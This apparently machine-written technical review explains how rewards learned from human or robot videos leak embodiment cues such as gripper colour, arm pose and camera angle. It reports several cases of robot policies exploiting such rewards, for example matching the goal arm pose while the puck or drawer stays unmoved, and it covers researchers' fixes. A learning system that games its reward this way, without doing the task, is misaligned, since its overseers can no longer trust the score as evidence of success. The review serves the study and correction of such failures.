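# How learned robot rewards leak cues from the demonstrator's body and camera, and how a new robot exploits them

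## What a transferred reward is and how the robot's body enters it

A transferred reward is a scoring function that engineers learn from videos of some bodies or cameras and then use to train a robot with a different body or camera. In a typical case, they learn the function from videos of people opening drawers, then use it to score camera images of a robot arm practising on a drawer. The score is meant to depend on the drawer, but it may also depend on the gripper's appearance, the arm's position, the speed of the motion or the camera angle. If it does, the robot can earn a high score in training while the drawer stays shut.

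The training method is reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into its next action. A reward is a number that rates the result. The robot acts, a program computes the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal goal, which is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of the rewards R for each state s and action a, with a discount γ that makes later rewards count for less. The task enters this sum only through R, so the algorithm will maximise R even if R is wrong.

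Engineers can write R by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual handwritten reward as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. Every new task needs its own reward, and on a real robot engineers must also find a way to measure those distances. Giving a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else is simpler, but a robot that has just started training almost never finishes, so it learns almost nothing. Researchers are therefore interested in learning a reward from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or machine doing the task successfully.

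### Why the videos come from other bodies

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* that robot recordings are expensive because they take hardware, supervision and real time, whereas human video is cheap and plentiful. Human video does not contain the motor commands that a robot would need to copy the motion, and a hand's commands would not fit a gripper anyway. But a reward can be learned without those commands, using only the images.

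The hand and the gripper differ in embodiment, the physical form of the agent doing a task, including its shape, arm, hand or gripper, and way of moving. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person scoops up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one, but both end with five pens in the cup. A reward that depended only on the pens and the cup would work for either body, and could also train a third that appears in none of the videos.

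In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), a reward learned from first-person videos of people doing household tasks raised a robot's success rate on a task by over 30% after an hour of real-world practice.

### Four forms of learned reward

The simplest form is a distance to a goal. An encoder f, a neural network, turns each image s into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training arranges these embeddings so that images from similar stages of the task lie close together. The reward is

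r(s) = −‖f(s) − g‖² / k

where g is the embedding of the goal and k is a scaling constant. Zakka and colleagues take g to be the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstration videos, and set k from the average distance between a first frame and the goal. The reward is negative far from the goal and climbs towards zero. Nothing in the formula specifies which part of the image has to match, so everything depends on what the encoder keeps and what it discards.

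A progress reward estimates how much of the task is done. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this is useful because a success signal at the end cannot distinguish a step that helped from one that undid earlier work. The simplest labels use elapsed time. In a successful video of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, and training minimises the squared error (rₜ − t/T)². Some methods also create artificial failures, for instance by shuffling or otherwise disturbing a successful video, and train the reward towards zero on those.

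A discriminator reward comes from a network D that receives observations from the demonstrator and the learner and estimates the probability that a given one came from the demonstrator. Żołna and colleagues give the learner the reward R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)), which is about 0.69 when D(s) is 0.5 and about 2.3 when D(s) is 0.9. The learner improves by becoming harder to tell from the demonstrator, and D keeps training as the learner improves.

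The newest kind of transferred reward comes from a large model trained on video and language, which takes a clip and a written instruction and returns a score. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models. Robometer takes eight frames of a robot's attempt and outputs a probability of success at the last frame. RoboReward-8B grades the attempt from 1 to 5, and *CriticHack* rescales the expected grade to between 0 and 1. This kind of transferred reward is the most ambitious because one model can serve many tasks and robots.

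### Leakage and exploitation

All four forms work from images. An image can be written as o(x, e), where x is the task state, the facts that decide whether the task is done, such as how far the drawer is open. The variable e is everything else that the body, its motion and the camera put into the picture, such as the colour of the gripper, the pose of the arm, the pace of the movement and the viewpoint. Each of these is an embodiment cue. The reward function R receives o(x, e) and has no separate access to x.

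Leakage is the change in the reward when the cue changes and the task state does not:

leakage = |R(o(x, e)) − R(o(x, e′))|, with x held fixed.

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, measured something very close to this. They filmed the same simulated moments from many cameras and computed how far a progress reward's predictions spread around their average. On a cube-picking task, with progress measured from 0 to 1, the spread was between 0.041 and 0.057 for a version of Robometer that they had tuned to the task in the ordinary way. Giving the model the camera's geometry lowered the spread to between 0.034 and 0.048. Leakage has to be judged against how much the reward moves when x itself changes. A 32-frame clip that runs from no progress to full progress gains only about 0.03 per frame, so a change of camera can move the reward more than one frame of real progress does.

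The robot's body would affect any reward function to some extent. If the arm hides the cube from one camera, the prediction from that camera has to be a guess. A second camera can supply the missing evidence, but better training cannot.

Exploitation occurs when training raises the learned reward through a cue without a matching rise in true success. True success means task completion, which a simulator or a person determines without using the learned reward. A bad policy alone does not establish exploitation, because training may have failed to raise the learned reward.

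Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how to check this in a setting without video or a change of body. They separate features that determine the true reward from nuisance features that only accompany them, and learn rewards from comparisons between pairs of runs. In one task, a simulated arm must bring its tip to a target. The learned reward ranked pairs of unseen runs correctly 96.6% of the time, but the policy trained on it made the arm fold up and spin. That policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Yet it reached the target in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for the other policy. The high score shows that the algorithm had optimised the learned reward successfully, and that the reward itself was wrong. The accuracy test did not reveal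 this because the test runs resembled the training runs and included nothing like the optimised policy's behaviour.

### Why successful demonstrations invite leakage

In every video of a person opening a drawer, the hand reaches the handle, then the arm draws back as the drawer slides out. A reward that tracked only the arm, or only the number of frames so far, would fit these videos about as well as one that tracked the drawer, so training on them does not favor the reward that tracks the drawer.

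A common test of a progress reward correlates its scores with elapsed time on successful runs. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, a clock that ignores the video scored a perfect 1.000 on this test, higher than every learned evaluator. On runs where the task stalled, went backwards or ended unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the task state in most cases. Tu and colleagues trained on real-robot videos with clock labels. To guard against reliance on elapsed time, they played some clips backwards, froze others partway or stepped them back a few frames, and matched the labels to the frame shown.

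Failures would break the pattern, but collections of demonstrations mostly lack them because failed attempts take time, can damage hardware, and tend to be filtered out by people who build datasets for imitation. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with human judgments of real robot runs. The models ranked pairs of runs as people did 72 to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use, where guessing gives 50%. In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl that the instruction told it not to touch, and all three models still give high scores. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy blame the shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. In one test, they found that including examples of failure in the prompt improved one model's agreement with people. This suggests that adding failures could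 help, though harder tasks may also just be harder to judge.

Mixing bodies in the training set should help, because a cue that varies from body to body no longer predicts progress, but it does not always work. *BATCH* (2026), which concerns robot control models rather than reward models, warns that models trained on human and robot video together can separate the two bodies and rely on cues specific to each.

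The problem is worse for discriminators. When every demonstration shows one body and every attempt by the learner shows another, D can tell them apart by the body alone. Żołna and colleagues add that the problem grows as the learner improves. Early in training, the learner behaves badly, and D can use its behaviour to tell the two apart. As that difference fades, D has to rely on whatever irrelevant differences remain, and the reward gets worse.

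### Cues the robot can and cannot change

How leakage affects training depends on whether the policy can control the cue. The colour of the gripper is a fixed cue because no action changes it. Arm pose and speed are controllable cues. The camera can be either, since a camera on a tripod stays still and one on the robot's wrist moves with the arm.

A formula that Luo and colleagues use makes the difference precise for one common kind of training, in which the algorithm maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The best policy then gives each run τ a probability

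p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β).

When the penalty is strong, a kind of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all runs. If an unfamiliar gripper lowers the reward of every run by the same amount, the factor exp(R/β) shrinks by the same proportion for every run, and the change cancels. This leakage therefore doesn't affect the result of training, even when it is large.

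A cue the robot can control behaves differently. Suppose a robot opens the drawer in 10% of its runs, holds its arm in the final pose beside a closed drawer in 20%, and flails in the remaining 70%, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Opening and posing both earn more than the average reward of 0.28. With β at 0.2, training raises opening to 64% and posing to 28%. If the robot instead never opened the drawer by chance, but posed in 20% of its runs and flailed in 80%, the same training would raise posing to 75% without producing any successes. The reward ranks an open drawer highest in both cases, but training can only amplify what the robot already does occasionally. This is a particular concern for new bodies, since an unfamiliar robot may seldom succeed by chance.

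Fixed cues can still do harm, because they need not shift all rewards equally. Suppose that D has learned to recognise the learner by its gripper, and rates its good behaviour at 0.01 and its bad behaviour at 0.001. The rewards are then about 0.010 and 0.001. If D had instead rated them at 0.5 and 0.2, the rewards would have been about 0.69 and 0.22. Good behaviour still earns more, but the gap is about 0.009 instead of 0.47, so the policy has little to learn from and the robot fails without exploiting anything. Żołna and colleagues call such a reward uninformative, and regard features beyond the agent's control, such as overall brightness, as an especially difficult case.

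### Three questions for any experiment

A reward leaks a cue if it responds to that cue while the task state stays the same. Testing for leakage requires matched images or videos but no robot training. Tu and colleagues ran this test for camera cues. They trained no policy on their rewards, so their results don't show whether a robot would exploit those cues.

Testing whether training exploited the cue requires training a policy and recording the learned reward and true success separately. Tien and colleagues did this and found that it did, but they used the reward on the same robot it was learned from.

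The strictest test of whether a reward transfers to a new body uses a held-out embodiment, a body left out when the reward was learned. Zakka and colleagues ran this test with simulated agents of different shapes. A new camera, or a repainted gripper on the same arm, is a milder change and supports a narrower conclusion. If a robot fails on a held-out body, the cause is uncertain until someone has checked for leakage and compared the two scores. Few studies do all of this, and fewer still get a positive result each time.

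## Gripper appearance: the light and dark gripper experiment

In 2019, Żołna and colleagues found that a difference in gripper colour was enough to spoil a learned reward. They were studying Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), the standard way to train a policy on a discriminator reward, and called their improved version Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL). Both methods train a small network from scratch for each task, so the work is dated compared with today's large pretrained reward models. But gripper colour is the easiest embodiment cue to reason about, because the robot cannot change it and it is unrelated to whether a block is off the table.

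### How a discriminator comes to rely on colour

Training adjusts the discriminator D to maximise

E_demonstrator[log D(s)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s))]

where s is a camera image and E stands for an average over the images of the demonstrator or the learner. This sum is highest when D is near 1 on the demonstrator's images and near 0 on the learner's. The learner then receives the reward R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

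A little algebra shows what this reward responds to. Suppose that image s occurs with probability p_E(s) in the demonstrations and p_L(s) in the learner's attempts. For a fixed learner, the best possible discriminator is D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_L(s)), and the reward becomes

R(s) = log(1 + p_E(s)/p_L(s)).

If the image consists of a task state x and a cue e, the ratio is a product:

p_E(s)/p_L(s) = (p_E(x)/p_L(x)) · (p_E(e | x)/p_L(e | x)).

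The task-state ratio, p_E(x)/p_L(x), compares how often the demonstrator and the learner reach a given state. The reward should depend only on this ratio. The colour ratio compares how their grippers look in that state. If the demonstrator's gripper is always dark and the learner's is always light, the colour ratio is zero for every image the learner can produce. The reward is then log 1 = 0, whether the block is on the table or in the air.

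Early in training, a real discriminator can use the learner's clumsy behaviour as well as the gripper's colour. As the learner improves, the task-state ratio approaches 1, and only colour still helps D tell the learner from the demonstrator. Żołna and colleagues point out that image generation, where adversarial training first succeeded, is easier in this respect. An image generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives and can eventually match them all, but a robot cannot change the colour of its gripper.

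### Lifting a block with a gripper of another colour

People steered a robot arm in a physics simulator with a hand-held controller and recorded 100 demonstrations of lifting a block. Żołna and colleagues then made the demonstrator's gripper light and the learner's dark, or the reverse, to imitate the scratches and wear that change a real robot after data collection. They measured true success by giving one point for each time step with the task solved, up to 200 per episode. The imitation methods never received these points in training.

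The experiment compared TRAIL with three main baselines. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's actions directly, without a reward. Plain GAIL uses the discriminator reward described above. The strongest baseline was GAIL with early stopping, which cuts the learner's episodes short so that successful behaviour rarely appears in images labelled "learner". The discriminator can then use behaviour to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator for longer.

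With matching grippers, GAIL with early stopping did at least as well as TRAIL on lifting, with a best average score in the first 12 hours of training of about 165, compared with about 155 for TRAIL. When the grippers didn't match, the performance of GAIL with early stopping fell, while TRAIL still solved the task and outscored the human demonstrators. The colour difference did not affect behaviour cloning, which has no discriminator, but behaviour cloning only partly solved lifting. Plain GAIL is a less informative comparison because it often failed even when the grippers matched.

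The drop occurred even though every discriminator trained on images with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. These changes apply to the whole image, so a dark gripper probably stays dark relative to the table behind it. Żołna and colleagues also argue against generic fixes of this kind more broadly, because a discriminator with enough capacity to recognise the block's position can recognise the gripper too. If colour is easier to learn than position, heavy regularisation may remove position, the useful feature, first.

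### Adding irrelevant blocks

The colour test gives indirect evidence of what went wrong inside the discriminator, through a fall in the policy's score. A companion experiment gives more direct evidence, but for a cue unrelated to the body. Żołna and colleagues kept the grippers identical and added two blocks, one blue and one green, that had no part in the task. The best average for GAIL with early stopping dropped from about 165 to about 30, while TRAIL reached about 180. The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations and classified images with any other layout as the learner's.

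Two checks support this explanation. GAIL with early stopping performed much better when the learner practised from layouts copied from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use the layout to identify the learner. Żołna and colleagues also collected 25 new demonstrations and withheld them from training. The ordinary discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but was below 0.5 on the new ones, so it misclassified competent human lifting as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar values to both sets of demonstrations.

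The hardest test combined the extra blocks with the mismatched gripper. GAIL made no progress. TRAIL learned more slowly than before, but it eventually outperformed behaviour cloning.

### A reward that only recognises the demonstrator

Żołna and colleagues also constructed the worst case by replacing the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every frame from a demonstration and 0 to every frame from the learner. A discriminator would converge to this rule if it identified the demonstrator perfectly from an irrelevant feature. The rule contains no information about which of the learner's attempts went well.

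On plain lifting, the learner still reached about half of TRAIL's reward. With the extra blocks, it learned almost nothing and averaged under 5 points out of 200.

Reaching half of TRAIL's reward is surprising when the learned reward scores every attempt at zero. It probably happens because the learning algorithm keeps the demonstrations in memory and trains on them alongside the learner's own experience. The demonstration frames carry a reward of 1, so the algorithm assigns a high value to situations that resemble them, and the policy moves towards those situations. A robot can therefore do moderately well on an easy task with a reward that only identifies the demonstrator, so partial success in training is weak evidence that a learned reward reflects how well the robot does the task.

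### How TRAIL removes the cue

To fix this, TRAIL finds images that differ only in irrelevant ways and stops the discriminator from telling them apart. The method has four steps.

1. Take the first ten frames of each demonstration and of each learner episode. The arm has barely moved, so these frames show the gripper, the lighting and the layout but almost no task behaviour. Żołna and colleagues call the two collections constraining sets.
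2. Measure how well D separates the two sets. Accuracy is the average of two shares: early demonstrator frames with D at or above ½, and early learner frames with D below ½.
3. If accuracy is ½ or more, subtract the usual objective on these frames, so that separating them now costs D something. If accuracy is below ½, leave them out.
4. Train D as usual on the ordinary images from the whole episode.

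With G as the ordinary discriminator objective, summed over a batch of images, D maximises

L = G(all frames) − c · G(early frames),

where c is 1 when accuracy is at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

If D gives 0.9 to an early demonstrator frame and 0.1 to an early learner frame, G for the pair is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21, and subtracting it adds 0.21 to L. If D gives 0.5 to both, G is about −1.39, and subtracting it adds 1.39. D therefore improves its objective by becoming unable to separate the early frames. Without the switch at ½, D would go on to learn the colours the wrong way round, and so would still be using colour. D can still use the height of the block, because a lifted block appears in the full demonstrations but hardly ever in the first ten frames.

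In tests on two other tasks, using anywhere from 1 to 20 frames worked well. Performance declined gradually beyond that, presumably because later frames begin to show the task itself. The sets can also be built from images of the demonstrator's and the learner's robots taking random actions. This worked about as well, but it requires access to the demonstrator's equipment.

Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that such sets can be difficult or impossible to build when the irrelevant difference changes during an episode. Early frames capture gripper colour, which is visible from the start, but they would miss a hand that wraps around the handle only when grasping it, or a characteristic arm pose at the end of the task. Running random actions might reveal some of these differences, but that isn't possible with a video from a stranger's kitchen. Incomplete sets should still help, because removing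 some irrelevant features is useful even when others remain. Żołna and colleagues also tried the feature-matching method from third-person imitation learning, which targets differences in viewpoint, and found it inadequate for their tasks.

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, took a different route and dropped the discriminator. They train one model to predict the demonstrator's next observation from the current one, and another to predict the learner's. The reward is the difference in log probability:

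r = log p_E(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) − log p_L(sₜ | sₜ₋₁).

A feature that never changes during an episode, such as gripper colour, is easy to predict from the previous observation, so it should have little effect on either term. A discriminator's score also depends on how common the previous observation was in the demonstrations, and a feature absent from them can lower that part of the score whatever the robot does next.

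Jaegle and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated control tasks by adding meaningless binary digits to the robot's state and holding them constant within each episode. The demonstrations contained only a limited pool of patterns, but the learner could encounter any pattern. With eight digits, their method still performed well when the pool shrank to ten patterns, while a well-tuned discriminator had already lost much of its performance. A gripper that is the same colour in every demonstration is a harsher case, equivalent to a pool of one. Their experiments used numerical states, and they expected images to require larger models and pose further difficulties.

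### What the colour test establishes

Żołna and colleagues changed only the gripper's colour, and the policy's score fell. This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the reward leaks gripper colour. They did not compare the discriminator's output on matched images of the two grippers, so the size of the leakage is unknown.

The learner did not exploit the gripper's colour in this experiment. Colour is a fixed cue, so the learner could not use it to raise its reward, and it failed to learn.

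The experiment also did not transfer the reward to a new body. Both grippers were on the same arm and had the same shape, joints and reach, differing only in colour. The discriminator trained on the learner's own images throughout, so the learner was not a held-out embodiment. The result shows what can go wrong when body and label coincide perfectly in the training data, but it does not measure how badly rewards transfer between robots.

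### From human hands to a reacher-grabber

Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023) changed the body much more in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*. They learned rewards from videos of human hands and tested them on a reacher-grabber, a long-handled claw for picking up things that are out of reach.

The training videos were 348 clips of people opening drawers, 419 of cupboards and 261 of refrigerators, all from Epic-Kitchens, a collection of first-person kitchen recordings. For each task, Chang and colleagues trained a progress reward to predict elapsed time from single images. They then recorded the reacher-grabber opening drawers and cupboards ten times each and refrigerators five times, and used the reward to order the frames. They compared that order with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated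 ones.

The experiment used three kinds of image. The first was the raw frame. In the second, a generative model painted out the hand or claw, filling the gap using earlier frames and what it had learned about how scenes generally look. The third added a green dot to the painted-out frame where the highest point of the hand or claw had been, which preserved some information about position but none about appearance.

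| Task | Raw frames | Hand or claw removed | Removed, with a dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 0.507 | 0.574 | 0.585 |
| Cupboard | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.582 |
| Refrigerator | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.605 | 0.614 |

Removing the body helped only a little on all three tasks. The rewards learned from raw frames of human hands already ordered the claw's frames moderately well, and removing the hand and the claw left most of the remaining error. The dot's contribution of 0.009 is very small for 25 recordings.

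The comparison doesn't isolate leakage. The table compares three rewards, each newly trained on a different kind of image, whereas leakage concerns how one reward responds to two bodies. Painting out the hand also reveals the part of the drawer behind it, which may account for some of the gain. Frame order is a flawed standard of truth, since a reward that tracked only elapsed time would score a perfect 1. The dot makes this worse because the hand's position follows elapsed time in a successful recording, so a reward could score well by following the dot without responding to the drawer.

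Chang and colleagues then trained a real robot, a Stretch RE2, with the drawer reward. The policy chose one number, how far to extend the gripper before closing it and pulling back. The robot made 20 attempts per round, and the next round's choices were based on the seven attempts with the highest learned reward. The reward based on painted-out frames with a dot led to higher success rates than either alternative. This test moved the reward to a new body and measured true success, but it does not show that the robot exploited the reward, because Chang and colleagues reported the success rates without showing that the learned reward rose while success did not. A policy with one number to adjust also has few ways to exploit a reward. Painting out one image took nearly 14 seconds, too slow for a robot that needs rewards in real time.

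Removing the robot's appearance seems to do little harm to a policy's performance. *Shadow* (2025) replaced the robot in camera images with a plain silhouette, and a policy trained and tested on those images scored 0.99 on a simulated stacking task, compared with 0.97 for the original images. *GenFlowRL* (2025) computes the reward from the object's movement alone. With five human demonstrations for each of four tasks, the reward rose steadily as a real robot arm repeated the person's motions. However, those motions were modelled on expert demonstrations, so a reward that tracked only elapsed time would also have risen steadily.

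### Tests on recent reward models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a reward model by recolouring or swapping the gripper while holding the task state fixed. Liang and colleagues list what is measured by 13 reward model benchmarks, including their own, and the list does not include this test.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this experiment. It scored reward models on different robots with the same task goals, for instance a pair of UR5e arms in place of the usual ARX arms in simulation. Most models kept their strengths. Robometer's score for separating successes from failures was 81 out of 100 on the usual robots and 85 on the others. But people operated the other robots separately, so the movements and task states changed along with the bodies. A stable average therefore doesn't show that the reward would stay the same if only the gripper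 changed.

Researchers do run matched tests for cameras. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two camera views of the same simulated run, and the reward changed by 3.2% for the paper's own model and 18.5% for ReWiND, an earlier model. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) trains on images edited by adding an obstruction, altering the background or recolouring an object other than the target, and each edited image keeps its original progress label. It would be easy to extend this method to recoloured grippers. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) does alter the gripper, by changing the geometry of its pads, but it tests nine robot control models and no rewards.

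The closest experiment concerns estimates of the task state. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) trained simple models on the internal features of larger, frozen networks to estimate how far a drawer was open. They then changed the robot's pixels but not the drawer's pixels or the physical scene. In a separate test, one robot control policy opened a drawer in 41 of 64 attempts without such a change and 36 of 64 with it, a difference that chance could explain.

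The estimates of the drawer's position were much more sensitive. With features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, the average error rose from 3.9 mm to 12.1 mm under one change to the robot's appearance and to 17.9 mm under another. Two changes to the background raised it only to 6.4 and 8.4 mm. These estimates are not rewards, but Rewarding DINO, a reward model described by Liang and colleagues, consists of a small network on top of frozen DINOv3 features. It would be a good first model to test in a modern version of the gripper experiment.

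## Arm pose: matching the goal image without moving the object

A robot can change its arm's pose, unlike its gripper's colour, so if a reward responds to pose, training can raise that reward without moving the object. The clearest early example comes from HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), a 2022 method by Alakuijala and colleagues that trained simulated robot arms on a reward learned from videos of people. HOLD is small and simple compared with today's video-language reward models, but researchers still use similar rewards as baselines, and in 2026 one such reward led to the same failure on a real robot.

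### Learning distances from human clips

HOLD scores an image by its distance to a goal image, a picture of the finished task from the robot's own camera. The distance d(s, g) should follow the number of time steps an expert would need to get from image s to goal g. Alakuijala and colleagues trained it on Something-Something v2, which has 220,847 clips, 168,913 of them in the training split. The clips average four seconds and show people performing 174 kinds of action with everyday objects, such as moving one thing closer to another. One network serves every task because the goal image specifies the task.

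Alakuijala and colleagues tried two training objectives. Time regression takes two frames from the same clip and trains the network to predict how many frames apart they are, by minimising

Σ (d(sₜ, sₜ₊δ) − δ)²

over every pair in which the second frame comes later. Any later frame can play the part of the goal, so a clip of 45 frames, the average length, supplies 990 training pairs. The order of the two frames matters, which lets the network learn that dropping a cup is quicker than lifting it back up.

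The time-contrastive objective avoids predicting exact times. It trains an encoder f so that frames close together in time get similar embeddings and frames further apart get different ones:

‖f(s) − f(s_near)‖² + m < ‖f(s) − f(s_far)‖²

Here s_near lies within 0.2 seconds of s, s_far lies more than 0.4 seconds away, and m is a margin. The distance to the goal is then ‖f(s) − f(g)‖. With either objective, the robot's reward after each action is

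r = −max(0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g)) / T

where s′ is the new image and T is a scaling constant. Subtracting d(g, g) corrects for a quirk of the regression version. People in the clips often idle after finishing, so the network can predict a positive distance between the goal and itself.

The method does not require robots to move at human speed. If a robot takes twice as long as a person at every step, all the true distances double but their order stays the same, and Alakuijala and colleagues argue that only the order has to transfer.

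### A matched arm and a misplaced puck

In the Pushing task, a simulated arm has to push a puck to a target position. When Alakuijala and colleagues trained a policy on HOLD's reward alone, it quickly learned to move the gripper to its position in the goal image, but it did not move the puck to the target. The policy stalled in the same way on Drawer Opening, where the arm matched the goal image but the drawer was not open.

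They take their explanation from Tian, Nair and colleagues' *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances* (2020). A functional distance counts the steps needed to get from one situation to another, however similar they look. Tian and colleagues expected such distances to depend too heavily on the fully actuated parts of a scene, those that motors move directly. The arm is fully actuated, but a puck moves only when something pushes it. Since the arm moves almost all the time, its displacement strongly predicts how many steps separate two images.

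The same reasoning applies to HOLD's human clips, which cover 174 kinds of action. The objects vary widely, but nearly every clip shows a moving hand. Both of HOLD's objectives use elapsed time as their only training signal, so both favour whichever cues predict it best.

The resulting incentive can be strong. In an invented example, the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal image, and the arm's mismatch adds 4 to the squared distance while the puck's adds 1. The reward starts at −5. Moving only the arm to its goal pose raises it to −1, achieving 80% of the possible gain.

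The remaining 20% of the gain is hard to collect, because the robot has to take its arm out of the goal pose to fetch the puck. If the detour takes 20 steps at a reward of −5 instead of −1, the robot loses 80 in reward. Having the puck in place then gains it 1 per step, so it needs another 80 steps to make up the loss, and an episode of Pushing lasts only 100. HOLD's time-contrastive version doesn't square the distance. In this example, that would cut the arm's share of the gain to 55% and the time needed to make up the loss to about 25 steps, which would weaken the incentive to hold the goal pose but not remove it.

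HOLD comes close to answering the three questions about leakage, exploitation and transfer. The reward transferred from human hands to a robot arm that appeared in none of the training videos. Judging by their behaviour, the policies also exploited it. The leakage is an inference from that behaviour, because Alakuijala and colleagues did not measure how much the reward changed when the arm varied and the puck stayed still.

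However, the change of body may not have caused the failure. Tian and colleagues trained and tested on the same robot and still had to correct for the arm. The problem also comes partly from the goal image, which shows both the arm's pose and the puck's position without indicating that only the puck matters. Even a reward that perfectly measured the match to the whole image would reward the robot for moving its arm into that pose.

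### Training on goals with the same arm pose

Tian and colleagues corrected for the arm by choosing training examples in which its position was uninformative. They learned the functional distance from recordings of 10,000 episodes in which their robot moved at random. For half of the training examples, the goal was a recorded image in which the arm's joints were in nearly the same position as in the current image. The objects in such a pair are usually in different places. The arm's position makes the two images look close, but the robot never got from one to the other in the data, so the network has to use the objects to tell them apart.

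This improved success at moving objects in simulation, especially on hard versions of the tasks, where the goal image shows the arm far from the object and the robot has to push the object into place and then withdraw. On a real robot, the full method closed a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts. A baseline that compared images pixel by pixel never closed it, because matching the arm's position in the goal image did not move the drawer into place.

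The correction made the robot worse at positioning its arm. On simulated goals that involved moving an object, the arm ended within 5 cm of its goal position in 64.4% of attempts with the correction and 83.4% without it. The version without the correction was worse at moving the object, as one would expect if giving the arm more weight in the distance leaves less for the object. On goals that required only arm movement, the difference was small: 89.2% with the correction and 91.6% without it.

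This correction could not be used directly in HOLD, because Tian and colleagues found their pairs by comparing readings from the robot's joints, and videos of people have no such readings. Software that estimates hand pose might provide a substitute, though its estimates would be noisier.

### A completion reward and an intermediate goal

Alakuijala and colleagues got HOLD to work by adding a sparse reward of 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise. They scaled the learned reward so that its penalty at the start of an episode was about a third of a point per step. Perfecting the arm pose could therefore raise the reward by at most about a third of a point per step, while having the puck in place added a full point.

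The learned reward then served mainly to guide exploration. It brought the gripper to the area where the puck had to go, so the robot was more likely to succeed by chance. With the time-contrastive version, the robot needed 80,000 practice steps on Pushing to reach a level that took 800,000 with the sparse reward alone.

When Alakuijala and colleagues made the learned distance reward 4.5 times larger in the regression version, the policy improved faster at first, but its performance was less stable later and dropped for a while. They suspected that the policy was fitting the distance reward at the expense of the completion reward. Adding the completion reward had outweighed the incentive to match the arm pose but had not removed it.

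Drawer Opening also needed an intermediate goal image, which showed the gripper inserted into the handle. The robot worked towards this image until the predicted distance stayed below 1 for three steps in a row, then switched to the final goal. Splitting the task probably helped because matching the arm's pose then advanced the task in both halves. The first half only requires getting the arm into position, and in the second the gripper is already in the handle, so moving the arm to its final pose also moves the drawer.

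With both aids, the time-contrastive version converged after 150,000 steps, at a level the sparse reward alone had not reached after 2.75 million steps. With the intermediate image but no completion reward, the regression version did about as well as the sparse reward.

These large savings show that the reward was useful, but not that it tracked the task. Zhang and colleagues caution that better policy performance does not by itself establish that a reward is faithful, since exploration and other parts of the training setup also affect performance. The engineers also had to supply a success detector for both tasks and an extra image for the drawer, and a learned reward is supposed to replace that kind of task-specific work. Alakuijala and colleagues also tested distances from R3M, a general-purpose image encoder trained on a much larger collection of first-person human video, and it needed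 the same aids as HOLD.

### Why closing a drawer was easier

HOLD did solve one task, Close Drawer, without a completion reward, after about 22,000 steps. This was one of three easier tasks, on which learning from the sparse reward alone was almost as fast as learning from a reward computed from the true positions of the robot and the objects.

A likely reason that closing a drawer worked and opening one did not is that an arm moving towards its goal pose pushes the drawer shut on the way. The amount of relevant human video does not explain the difference, since Something-Something v2 has 62 labelled clips of people closing drawers and 67 of people opening them. If the arm's movement does explain it, the success is compatible with a reward that responds mostly to the arm. Tian and colleagues' test with a real drawer supports this explanation. The arm could reach its goal pose there with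 the drawer still open, and the pixel-based baseline failed every time. The same leakage can therefore be harmless or make the robot fail, depending on whether the arm can reach the pose in the goal image without doing the task.

### Scores on human video did not predict robot performance

Robot training is slow, so Alakuijala and colleagues hoped to pick the best reward network by testing candidates on human clips kept out of training. One measure was Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the frames. The scores did not predict how well a robot would learn.

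On Pushing, networks with lower correlations even tended to do better. Among the regression networks, the one with the lowest correlation, 0.671, trained policies slightly faster than two others that scored 0.714. Among the time-contrastive networks, one that scored 0.625, the lowest of all five networks, did better than one that scored 0.656 and produced the tenfold saving on Pushing.

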